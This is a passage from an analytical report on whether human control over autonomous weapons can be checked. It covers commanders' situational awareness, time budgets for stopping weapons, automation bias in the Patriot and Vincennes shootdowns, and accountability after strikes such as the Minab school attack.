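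Moyes thought that limits on how often and how heavily a weapon may strike would require "metrics that are perhaps inevitably arbitrary", and for the time being he preferred general principles. The numerical limits in the Convention on Cluster Munitions are easy to check, but they do not necessarily favour the most accurate weapon. The SMArt 155 and the BONUS fall outside the ban because, among other things, each shell carries two submunitions that each weigh more than four kilograms. The American CBU-105 bomb carries 40 warheads of about 3.4 kilograms each, so the ban covers it, although Jenzen-Jones considers it the most precisely delivered of the five weapons in the comparison. The treaty's drafters were mainly worried about area effects and unexploded submunitions.

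In 2016 Moyes illustrated the problem of the threshold with a weapon that strikes the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. If the group stands in a bounded area that the commander knows about, one legal judgement about the whole group might be reasonable. Moyes asked at what point that judgement becomes unreasonable as the group spreads over a wider area about which the commander knows less. He found no answer in the law, which leaves the extent of a "specific military objective" as open as that of an attack.

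One case from 2003 lies somewhere in the middle of that range. During the advance on Kirkuk in Iraq, an American soldier who directed air strikes faced armoured vehicles, artillery, unarmoured vehicles and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. He asked for 16 CBU-105s, which together carried 640 warheads that each searched for its own target. The strike was over in about five minutes. The Iraqi forces were resisting the advance, which makes a single judgement about the ridge easier to defend. If the same units had been scattered over 40 kilometres of farmland, the soldier would have known much less about what else the warheads might find. No rule sets the distance at which he should have split the attack into several.

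Commanders can also control what is in the area. A CCW rule on certain landmines requires soldiers to monitor a marked perimeter and to use fencing or other means to keep civilians out. This brings d and r in the formula close to zero, so it matters less what the sensor might confuse. A fence is easy to inspect. Moyes cautioned that fences decay, that guards may have to flee, and that such measures shift part of the burden onto civilians. Fencing and monitoring are also of little use for artillery fired into enemy-held territory.

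### Measuring what people know

Documents can show that a commander received the right information, but not that he or she took it in. Psychologists can measure a person's grasp of what is happening around them, which they call situation awareness. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes two methods. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers pause a simulation and ask the operator about the surroundings. The questions have to be relevant to the task and have clearly right or wrong answers. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, researchers ask questions while the task continues.

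SAGAT has a good record in experiments. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of such measures across several fields, reports an analysis of 152 studies that used SAGAT to compare conditions, such as different displays or levels of expertise. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5 per cent of them, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used the method as intended. These percentages do not measure how accurately SAGAT can establish what one particular person knew.

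Researchers have used SAGAT with military staff. In the 2016 study *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a training exercise paused twice a day while command staff answered a questionnaire on their screens. The staff were sharing information in a command organisation, not launching weapons that choose their own targets. It is unclear whether anyone has tested users of such weapons in this way.

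An army could use SAGAT in training by pausing a simulated mission just before launch and asking how many civilian vehicles are in the search area, which of them would match the target profile, and when the last image was taken. The scenario's writers would know the right answers, and the army could set a pass mark. A weapon reviewer could use the results to judge whether a given display and training course usually leave people well informed. An investigator could not use the method to find out what a commander knew in a real attack, because SAGAT depends on pauses and on knowing the events in advance. The investigator can't infer knowledge from the attack's results either, because performance doesn't always reflect awareness, and a commander who knew nothing about the traffic may have been lucky.

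Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines, argued at the CCW in April 2016 that humanitarian law presupposes abilities of situational awareness that it "does not, and cannot, fully specify" (Suchman 2016, *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*). She meant this as an argument against autonomous weapons, since engineers cannot program what nobody can spell out. But it also applies to any questionnaire for commanders, because an officer might answer every question about vehicles correctly and not realise that it is market day. A questionnaire with gaps would still expose serious ignorance, but it could not show that a commander knew enough. Lawyers are still examining what the law demands, and *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari 2026) examines what the duty to verify targets requires when a weapon selects them.

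### Indicators, thresholds and access

An assessor can check what information a commander had, but can only partly check whether it was enough. The indicators are a dated order, the tests behind the target profile, the area and duration in the mission plan, and the age of the last image. There is little evidence of what the commander understood during a real attack beyond his or her own testimony.

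Only the outcome sought has anything like a threshold, because an order either names a specific military objective or does not. Even then, how wide an objective may be is open to argument. Caps on area and duration for each class of target profile would add more thresholds, as would a maximum age for the commander's information. An assessor could then find a breach without knowing what the commander was thinking.

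The main obstacle to checking what a commander knew is that armed forces and manufacturers hold nearly all of the evidence. KNDS's product page, *155mm Bonus*, advertises the shell as combat proven by the French Army, so French officials presumably have records of what the crews were told, where they aimed and what the submunitions hit. An outside investigator would need their permission to see those records.

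## Can timely action and intervention be checked?

Article 36's third element, which grew out of the "positive action" the organisation had asked for in 2013, has two requirements. Someone must launch the weapon while the information behind the decision is still valid, and it must be possible to stop the weapon afterwards. A force can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a gun crew may fire seconds after looking at the target area but have no way to recall the shell. A drone crew may be able to recall its drone at any moment but have launched it using images from the day before.

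Roff and Moyes wrote that "timely" may range "from picoseconds to hours or days", depending on the technology, the context, the harm the weapon might do by accident and the structures of accountability around it. A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, so only a machine could act at that end of the range. Whether an action is timely depends on how long a correction takes compared with the time left before the harm is unavoidable. An hour's delay may not matter for a mine in an empty strait, but a second may be too long for a gun firing at aircraft. No single figure could define "timely" for every weapon, but the two durations can be compared for one weapon in one setting.

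### The launch

To check whether a launch was timely, an assessor can compare the time of the last image or report with the time of the order. The acceptable delay depends on how quickly information about the area becomes outdated. In 2014 Article 36 argued that a commander can judge conditions more reliably if little time passes between choosing the target area and the attack.

It can be harder to establish which act was the launch. The US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator halts it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, describes what went wrong with it in Iraq in 2003. After a Patriot shot down a British Tornado, commanders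 had units put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and a tactical director ordered the launchers back to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the units under him were in automatic mode, the order made the first available launcher fire, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18.

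A log of that engagement would show a human order, based on fresh data, just before the launch. An assessor who looked only at the times would pass the engagement, even though the director had not decided to attack anything. The assessor also needs evidence that the person knew the act would release the weapon. The current American directive on autonomous weapons, as annotated by CNAS (2023), requires interfaces to make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A reviewer could test an interface by asking trained operators what each command will do.

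### A time budget for the stop

For a particular weapon, an assessor can work out the time for intervention that the ICRC left open in 2019. Before anyone can stop a weapon, it has to report what it is doing, the supervisor has to understand that something is wrong, and a stop command has to reach the weapon. Call these times r, u and s. Let W be the time between the event that calls for a stop and the last moment at which a stop command still works. A person can intervene only if

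r + u + s ≤ W

Suppose, as an invented example, that reporting takes 5 seconds, understanding takes 20 seconds and the stop command takes 2 seconds. Intervention would then take 27 seconds, which is possible during a 20-minute search but not during a 10-second one.

The length of the search only approximates W, because W starts with the event. If refugees enter the area ten minutes before the search ends, the supervisor has ten minutes to intervene. If the weapon mistakes a bus for a tank and dives at once, the supervisor has only the length of the dive, however long the weapon had been circling.

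| Invented case | Time available | Time needed | Can the supervisor stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery submunition, 10-second search | 10 s at most | 27 s | No |
| Loitering munition, refugees arrive halfway through a 20-minute search | 600 s | 27 s | Yes |
| Same munition, strikes 8 seconds after matching a bus to its target profile | 8 s | 27 s | No |
| Same munition, waits 40 seconds after a match | 40 s | 27 s | Yes, with 13 s to spare |
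| Two such munitions report a match at the same moment to one supervisor | 40 s | 27 s for the first, at least 47 s for the second | Only one of them |

A long search lets a supervisor call off an attack if circumstances change. It does not protect against a wrong match unless the weapon also waits before it strikes. The Article 36 questions for weapon reviewers cover the report and the ability to deactivate the weapon, but not how long a person needs between the two.

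An assessor could measure r and s on a test range. Measuring u takes trained crews in a simulator, and the average would mislead, because if crews need 20 seconds on average and the weapon leaves them exactly 20, many will be too late. The test should use a time that nearly all crews achieve, and somebody has to decide whether "nearly all" means 95 per cent or 99.

What the system does without human input also matters. If the supervisor runs out of time, the Patriot fires in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode. If an enemy jams the radio link, r becomes infinite, so a weapon that fires unless stopped can no longer be stopped, while one that needs approval does not fire.

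Twenty seconds for understanding may be far too little. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, put about four minutes between the aircraft's first appearance on the ship's radar and the decision to fire, nearly nine times the 27 seconds in the example. In that time the crew came to believe that the climbing airliner was a descending fighter. The captain did not know that the ship's Aegis combat system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain of the frigate USS Sides had the same radar data and about as much time, but held fire because the aircraft did not behave like a fighter.

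### Do people use the time they have?

The time budget shows only that a person could intervene. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (errors of omission).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a survey experiment on how people respond to advice, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Michael Horowitz also co-wrote the 2015 CNAS definition of meaningful human control. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described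 the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

The predicted chance of switching answers after advice from an algorithm was 20 per cent for participants who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a switch may correct a wrong first answer. Participants also had good reason to take advice, because they were right only 53 per cent of the time in the untimed practice rounds, barely better than chance.

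In the follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin measured errors directly and used people closer to the job. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the algorithm's advice against the picture.

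| Result | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted share of trials in which the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told it was thoroughly tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing, while the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues think that training may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not test this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and they took the survey three years after the public did. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice against the public's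 52 per cent, although the gap in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

These results offer little evidence about intervention. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants had no opportunity to act unprompted. Participants who did nothing kept their own first answer, whereas someone supervising a weapon in automatic mode who does nothing lets the machine's choice stand. The cadets' reluctance to switch, which protected them from bad advice, could therefore make them slow to stop a bad attack.

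Evidence on omission comes mainly from operations. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the 2003 war hit friendly aircraft. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so before the missile hit the F-18, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do. He concludes that people are very poor at sustained watching and that expecting reliable supervision of a complex automated system is often unreasonable. This is an expert's account, not a controlled study, but he had warned the Army of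 these problems in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reliable technology, which Article 36 also calls for, can therefore make timely intervention less likely, because supervisors who have never seen a weapon fail have little reason to watch it closely.

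Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) places the fault earlier. It examines both the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns and argues that procurement officials and contractors had developed the software in ways that set its users up to fail. The reassigned track number on the Vincennes fits that explanation. If Ding is right, an assessor who studies only the operator's attention will miss much of the cause. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) supports checks before the government awards a contract, arguing that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service.

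### The Brimstone missile

In a 2014 paper, Article 36 cited the British Brimstone missile as an example of armed forces already insisting on supervision. It reported that the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, the orders that tell troops when they may use force, required a person to monitor each engagement until impact. This rule led to the laser guidance that Amoroso and Tamburrini mentioned, because the missile's original radar mode chose targets itself.

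Article 36 took the story from Marsh (2014), in *Defining the Scope of Autonomy*, a brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Marsh relied on a trade article, Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, which says that a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on the missile's radar. All three accounts of the rule therefore go back to one article, which does not quote the rule.

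The requirement to watch until impact is unusually easy to check, because it has a definite end point and aircraft can record what the crew saw. Watching alone does not ensure that anyone can stop the missile. Brimstone is supersonic and had a range of 12 kilometres, which a missile flying at the speed of sound covers in about 35 seconds. A supervisor who needed the invented 27 seconds would have 8 to spare at full range and would be too late at half that distance. Laser guidance may reduce the time needed, because the person keeping the laser on the target until impact is already looking at it. Having that task may also prevent boredom better than an instruction to pay attention.

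The British kept the autonomous mode. In September 2011 Tornado aircraft over Libya fired about two dozen Brimstones in a single radar-guided salvo at a concentration of armoured vehicles, and the crews saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. The requirement to monitor applied only to one campaign and was not necessarily a legal one. Geiß and Siegrist, in *Has the armed conflict in Afghanistan affected the rules*, found that policy and operational considerations had made some rules of engagement in Afghanistan stricter than humanitarian law. The episode shows that a force can require human monitoring and modify a weapon to allow it, but not that existing law demands this.

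### Weapons that must act faster than people

No supervisor could watch some defensive weapons in this way. Many of the guns and missiles that protect ships and bases at close range take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it, according to open sources collected by Bode and Watts. Even if the report and the stop command took no time, a supervisor would have only those six seconds to understand the situation. Delaying a ship's defences long enough to allow a veto could get the crew killed. Hawley, who has doubts about automation, accepts that defence against ballistic missiles is too fast and complex for a person to take part directly. A War on the Rocks commentary, *When the world's at stake*, gives ship self-defence as a case in which a weapon works better without a person in the loop, and warns that the illusion of control can distract from other solutions.

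Bode and Watts reply that supervisors of such weapons already have a minimal yet impossibly complex role, and that years of use have lowered the level of human control states consider appropriate. This is a fair objection to the claim that people control each shot, but it is little help to a crew with only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

A more practical reply is that people can intervene by changing the weapon's mode instead of stopping each shot. Someone has to switch these systems to automatic and can switch them back. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an airliner is 50 kilometres from a ship and approaching at 250 metres per second. It will arrive in 200 seconds, so a supervisor who needs 27 seconds has time to take the weapon out of automatic mode. A supervisor who notices the airliner can prevent a shot at it, even though nobody can veto a shot at an incoming missile.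 An automatic stop, such as a block on firing at aircraft that transmit a civilian code, would also satisfy Roff and Moyes's wording. A person would have designed that safeguard, but nobody would intervene during the attack.

The argument from speed also applies to fewer cases than it is sometimes used for. A defender has to react at the speed of an incoming missile, but a force that sends out a weapon to search for vehicles chooses its own timing and can build in a pause. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Harpy-class loitering munitions alongside the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as autonomous systems that have been in service for decades. The need to react within seconds explains why the three defensive systems are autonomous, but not why a munition that searches for its target is.

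Even in defence, the justification for automatic fire can be extended beyond the threat it was meant for. Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, and units were at first instructed not to use the automatic mode. After units used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it. In 2003 the system classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and fired towards the F-18 because of a false missile track. A rule that allows automatic fire only against missiles therefore depends on how the system classifies what it detects. An assessor would also have to ask what else was likely to be in the sky.

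### What an assessor could establish

Of the two demands, the chance to stop comes closer to being checkable. The times r, u, s and W are observable indicators, and comparing them gives a threshold in which only the share of crews who must be fast enough has to be negotiated. The recorded times are a good indicator for the launch, but it has no threshold until a state sets a maximum age for the information.

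It is much harder to establish whether a supervisor was paying attention. A log without stop commands could come from an alert crew with nothing to stop or from a crew that was not looking. Since 2003 the US Army has included incidents like the Patriot shootdowns in its training. An army could measure vigilance in exercises by feeding in false tracks and counting how many the crews catch, but an assessor would still need a pass mark.

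Again, only the state that owns the weapon has the access needed to check. Its reviewers could run the time-budget test before buying the weapon. Outside researchers have less to work with. Bode and Watts found that many capabilities of air defence systems are not public, and they had to rely partly on manufacturers' marketing. The states' draft elements of December 2025 did not require such a test. They made timely deactivation optional, so a weapon that left its supervisor no time to intervene could still have complied.

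## Can accountability be checked?

Article 36's fourth element, "accountability to a certain standard", expresses the idea that someone should have to answer for it if a weapon kills the wrong people and nobody stopped it in time. Article 36 wrote very little about this element. Its April 2016 paper on the key elements uses the phrase only in the opening list. Further on, Richard Moyes gives the subject two sentences under a different heading, "a framework of accountability", where he extends accountability from the commander responsible for an attack to those who make and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information behind the decision. He does not specify who would judge these people, by what rule or with what consequences, so the "certain standard" remains undefined.

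### Part of control or a result of it?

In their joint paper of the same month, Roff and Moyes described two functions of accountability. It assigns responsibility to particular people after an attack, and it gives designers and operators a reason to take care beforehand because they expect consequences. They wanted penalties to match the severity of the harm and the wrongdoing, "whether intentional or inadvertent", and anyone who failed to intervene to be identifiable.

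The ICRC and most campaigners came to treat accountability as something that control makes possible, whereas Article 36 kept it as an element of control. Suppose two commanders launch the same weapon with the same information, but one army investigates every civilian death and the other investigates none. The investigations don't change how much control either commander had over the attack. But over several years the first army will probably learn which sensors and intelligence to distrust, and its commanders will gain control as a result. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, similarly told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that a force that does not assess the effects of its AI tools cannot tell whether they make things better or worse. An assessor should therefore leave accountability out when judging control over a single attack,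 but count it when judging an army.

### Command responsibility and state responsibility

The element relies on two older bodies of law. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only to commanders who have effective control, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish. Roff and Moyes explain that holding a commander liable without such control would be strict liability, or liability without fault. A commander who has lost control is therefore harder to prosecute, as the campaigners had warned.

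Command responsibility does not fit weapons neatly, because it concerns subordinates who commit crimes, and a missile can neither commit a crime nor be punished. Article 36's question to weapon reviewers about command responsibility therefore makes most sense for the soldiers who operate the weapon. A commander's own choice to launch it falls under the rules on committing or ordering crimes, which generally require intent.

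A state is responsible when its conduct breaches one of its obligations, whether or not any individual is guilty. What its soldiers do counts as its conduct, whether they fire a rifle or release a weapon that picks its own targets. If an army could feasibly have verified a target and did not, the state may have broken the law even if nobody meant any harm. But Crootof (2026) points out in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that even a finding against the state does not guarantee that individual civilians receive compensation.

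### The accountability gap

Human Rights Watch argued in a 2015 report that autonomous weapons open an accountability gap, and its argument starts from this requirement of intent. If a commander launches an autonomous weapon in good faith and it destroys a school bus, neither the commander nor the programmer, who may have finished work years earlier, intended that. Nobody can put the weapon on trial either.

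Roff and Moyes reply that much of the difficulty comes from treating weapons as moral or legal agents when they are tools. In the paper on the key elements, Moyes gave the example of a machine programmed to apply force to the heat patterns of armoured vehicles. The machine runs a process rather than applying the law, and the commander has to anticipate the results when judging whether the attack is lawful. A commander who fires such a weapon at a car park full of warm engines cannot blame the sensor. Roff also compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and divers. A handler who fails to train or look after the animal may be guilty of dereliction of duty, and an investigator could check training records for that kind of failure.

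The reply is convincing for commanders who knew the risk or were careless enough to breach a duty. It is less convincing for a careful commander whose weapon does something nobody foresaw, the case Crootof raised against campaigners in 2016. Recklessness lies between these cases. Roff and Moyes wrote that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness in hostilities, though in 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in its judgment on General Stanislav Galić, that "wilfully" attacking civilians can include doing so recklessly. Roff and Moyes suggested that states could refine commanders' duties using ideas such as strict liability, recklessness and dereliction of duty.

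The gap also predates autonomous weapons. Crootof cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". She accepts that criminal liability requires wilfulness and that state responsibility requires a wrongful act, but together these standards leave accidents without a remedy. Autonomous weapons could widen the gap, because people would choose less of what happens in an attack.

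### What an assessor could observe

An assessor can look for evidence that a force can trace an attack to people and does so, whatever the law says. The table compares five kinds of evidence with the drafts that states negotiated in the CCW from December 2025 to September 2026.

| Evidence | Question for the assessor | Closest requirement in the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Is there a record of what the system recommended or did, and when? | The word "traceable", added in July 2026 |
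| Named approver | Does the record name the person who approved the target or the launch? | Individual accountability and a responsible chain of command, with no duty to record a name |
| Retained data | Does the force still have the images and the software version behind the decision? | "Traceable" again, if it covers reconstructing the data, as the United Kingdom understood it |
| Investigation | Did the force open one? | Internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting, in the text of December 2025; the last draft dropped these words |
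| Publication | Did the force publish the findings? | None |

All five questions have yes-or-no answers, unlike most questions about what a commander understood, but a yes can still mean little. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation that the civilian harm monitor Airwars published with The Independent, quotes an Israeli intelligence source on Lavender, a program that at one stage marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets because of their apparent links to Hamas. The source said they spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A log of those approvals might still show a named person for every target.

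In the main case in the same investigation, an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in February 2024. The strike was part of a wave that hit more than 85 targets, and an American official said that month that machine learning had helped to identify them. The US military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When the journalists asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had been used in the targeting process, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those the official had described. The second answer may mean only that the spokesperson could not tell which strikes the official meant. But if the military had kept a log of the program's part in each strike, it could have established whether AI was used in this one.

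An investigation may also overlook the technology involved. Airwars reviewed hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and found that they had not examined the technology behind the choice of target. The assessments were not designed to do so, since they exist mainly to establish whether civilians were harmed. The student's family received a letter of condolence that did not describe the circumstances of the strike or any accountability process.

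American policy moved both towards and away from accountability. The agency that runs Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding targets with computer vision, introduced a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products, a small step towards a log. But according to Crootof, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled the offices that an earlier administration had set up to reduce civilian harm and eliminated their roughly 166 posts. Such offices serve Roff and Moyes's second function, since they turn past mistakes into changes of practice. Crootof cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the American military for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent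 audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. American officials have confirmed to several news organisations that the United States was involved.

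The Minab strike was part of a campaign in which the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes as a program for data fusion and decision support. Maven helps staff identify targets and choose weapons, but people reviewed the targets and decided to strike them. Because the strike did not involve an autonomous weapon system, it can't show whether anyone would answer for a weapon that selects targets by itself. It is an easier test of accountability because there were human decisions to trace.

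Reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. Reuters reported that the officials who assembled the targeting packages appeared to have used out-of-date information. Public sources showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not exchange data.

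AI's role is disputed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that Pentagon investigators had found two contributing causes, reliance on AI-assisted targeting and stale satellite images. Other press reports describe ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, a form of automation bias. Semafor's sources blamed people. According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. These accounts are partly compatible, because software that accurately displays an old record may not be faulty, and staff may still trust it too much. An outsider would need the logs to know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, moved it up a list or only displayed a file that someone had prepared earlier.

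The case supports Moyes's view that accountability must extend beyond the person who launches an attack. He expected investigators to start with that person's decision and perhaps find the fault elsewhere, such as in inaccurate information about the place of attack. At Minab, the failure seems to trace back to whoever maintained the target file and to the systems that failed to pass on the note. Roff and Moyes also wanted liability to be shared fairly among those involved, which is harder when many people each contribute a small omission.

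It also shows that a human decision does not by itself close the accountability gap. If everyone involved believed the site was military, nobody intended to hit a school, and a war crimes prosecution is unlikely. The United States might still be responsible as a state if its forces could feasibly have checked what the site was. The analyst's note and the satellite images suggest that they could have, but that depends on what the staff had the time and means to do that day, and the Pentagon holds that evidence.

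*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN) reports that the Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that more than two dozen Democratic senators asked in July for an unclassified account within a week. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. Admiral Brad Cooper, who directs the war effort, had called the investigation "complex" because the school lay on an active cruise missile base. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the missile was American and doubted that the military would ever know. On 26 November, 271 days after the strike, O'Connor reported that the findings were still unpublished.

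### Indicators, thresholds and access

The indicators of accountability are clearer than those of information or of action and intervention. They are whether a force has a log, a named approver and the original data, and whether it opened an investigation. Neither Article 36 nor the states' drafts set a threshold, although setting one would need no technical argument. A treaty or a national policy could require the name of whoever approved each target, a minimum period for keeping the data, and an unclassified account within a fixed number of days of any strike that kills civilians.

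Accountability fails the condition of access because the force under suspicion keeps the records, runs the investigation and decides what to publish. If there had been a deadline of, say, 180 days, anyone could have established by the end of August that the Pentagon had missed it in the Minab case. There was no deadline, so even the senators who oversee the US military could only ask for answers.
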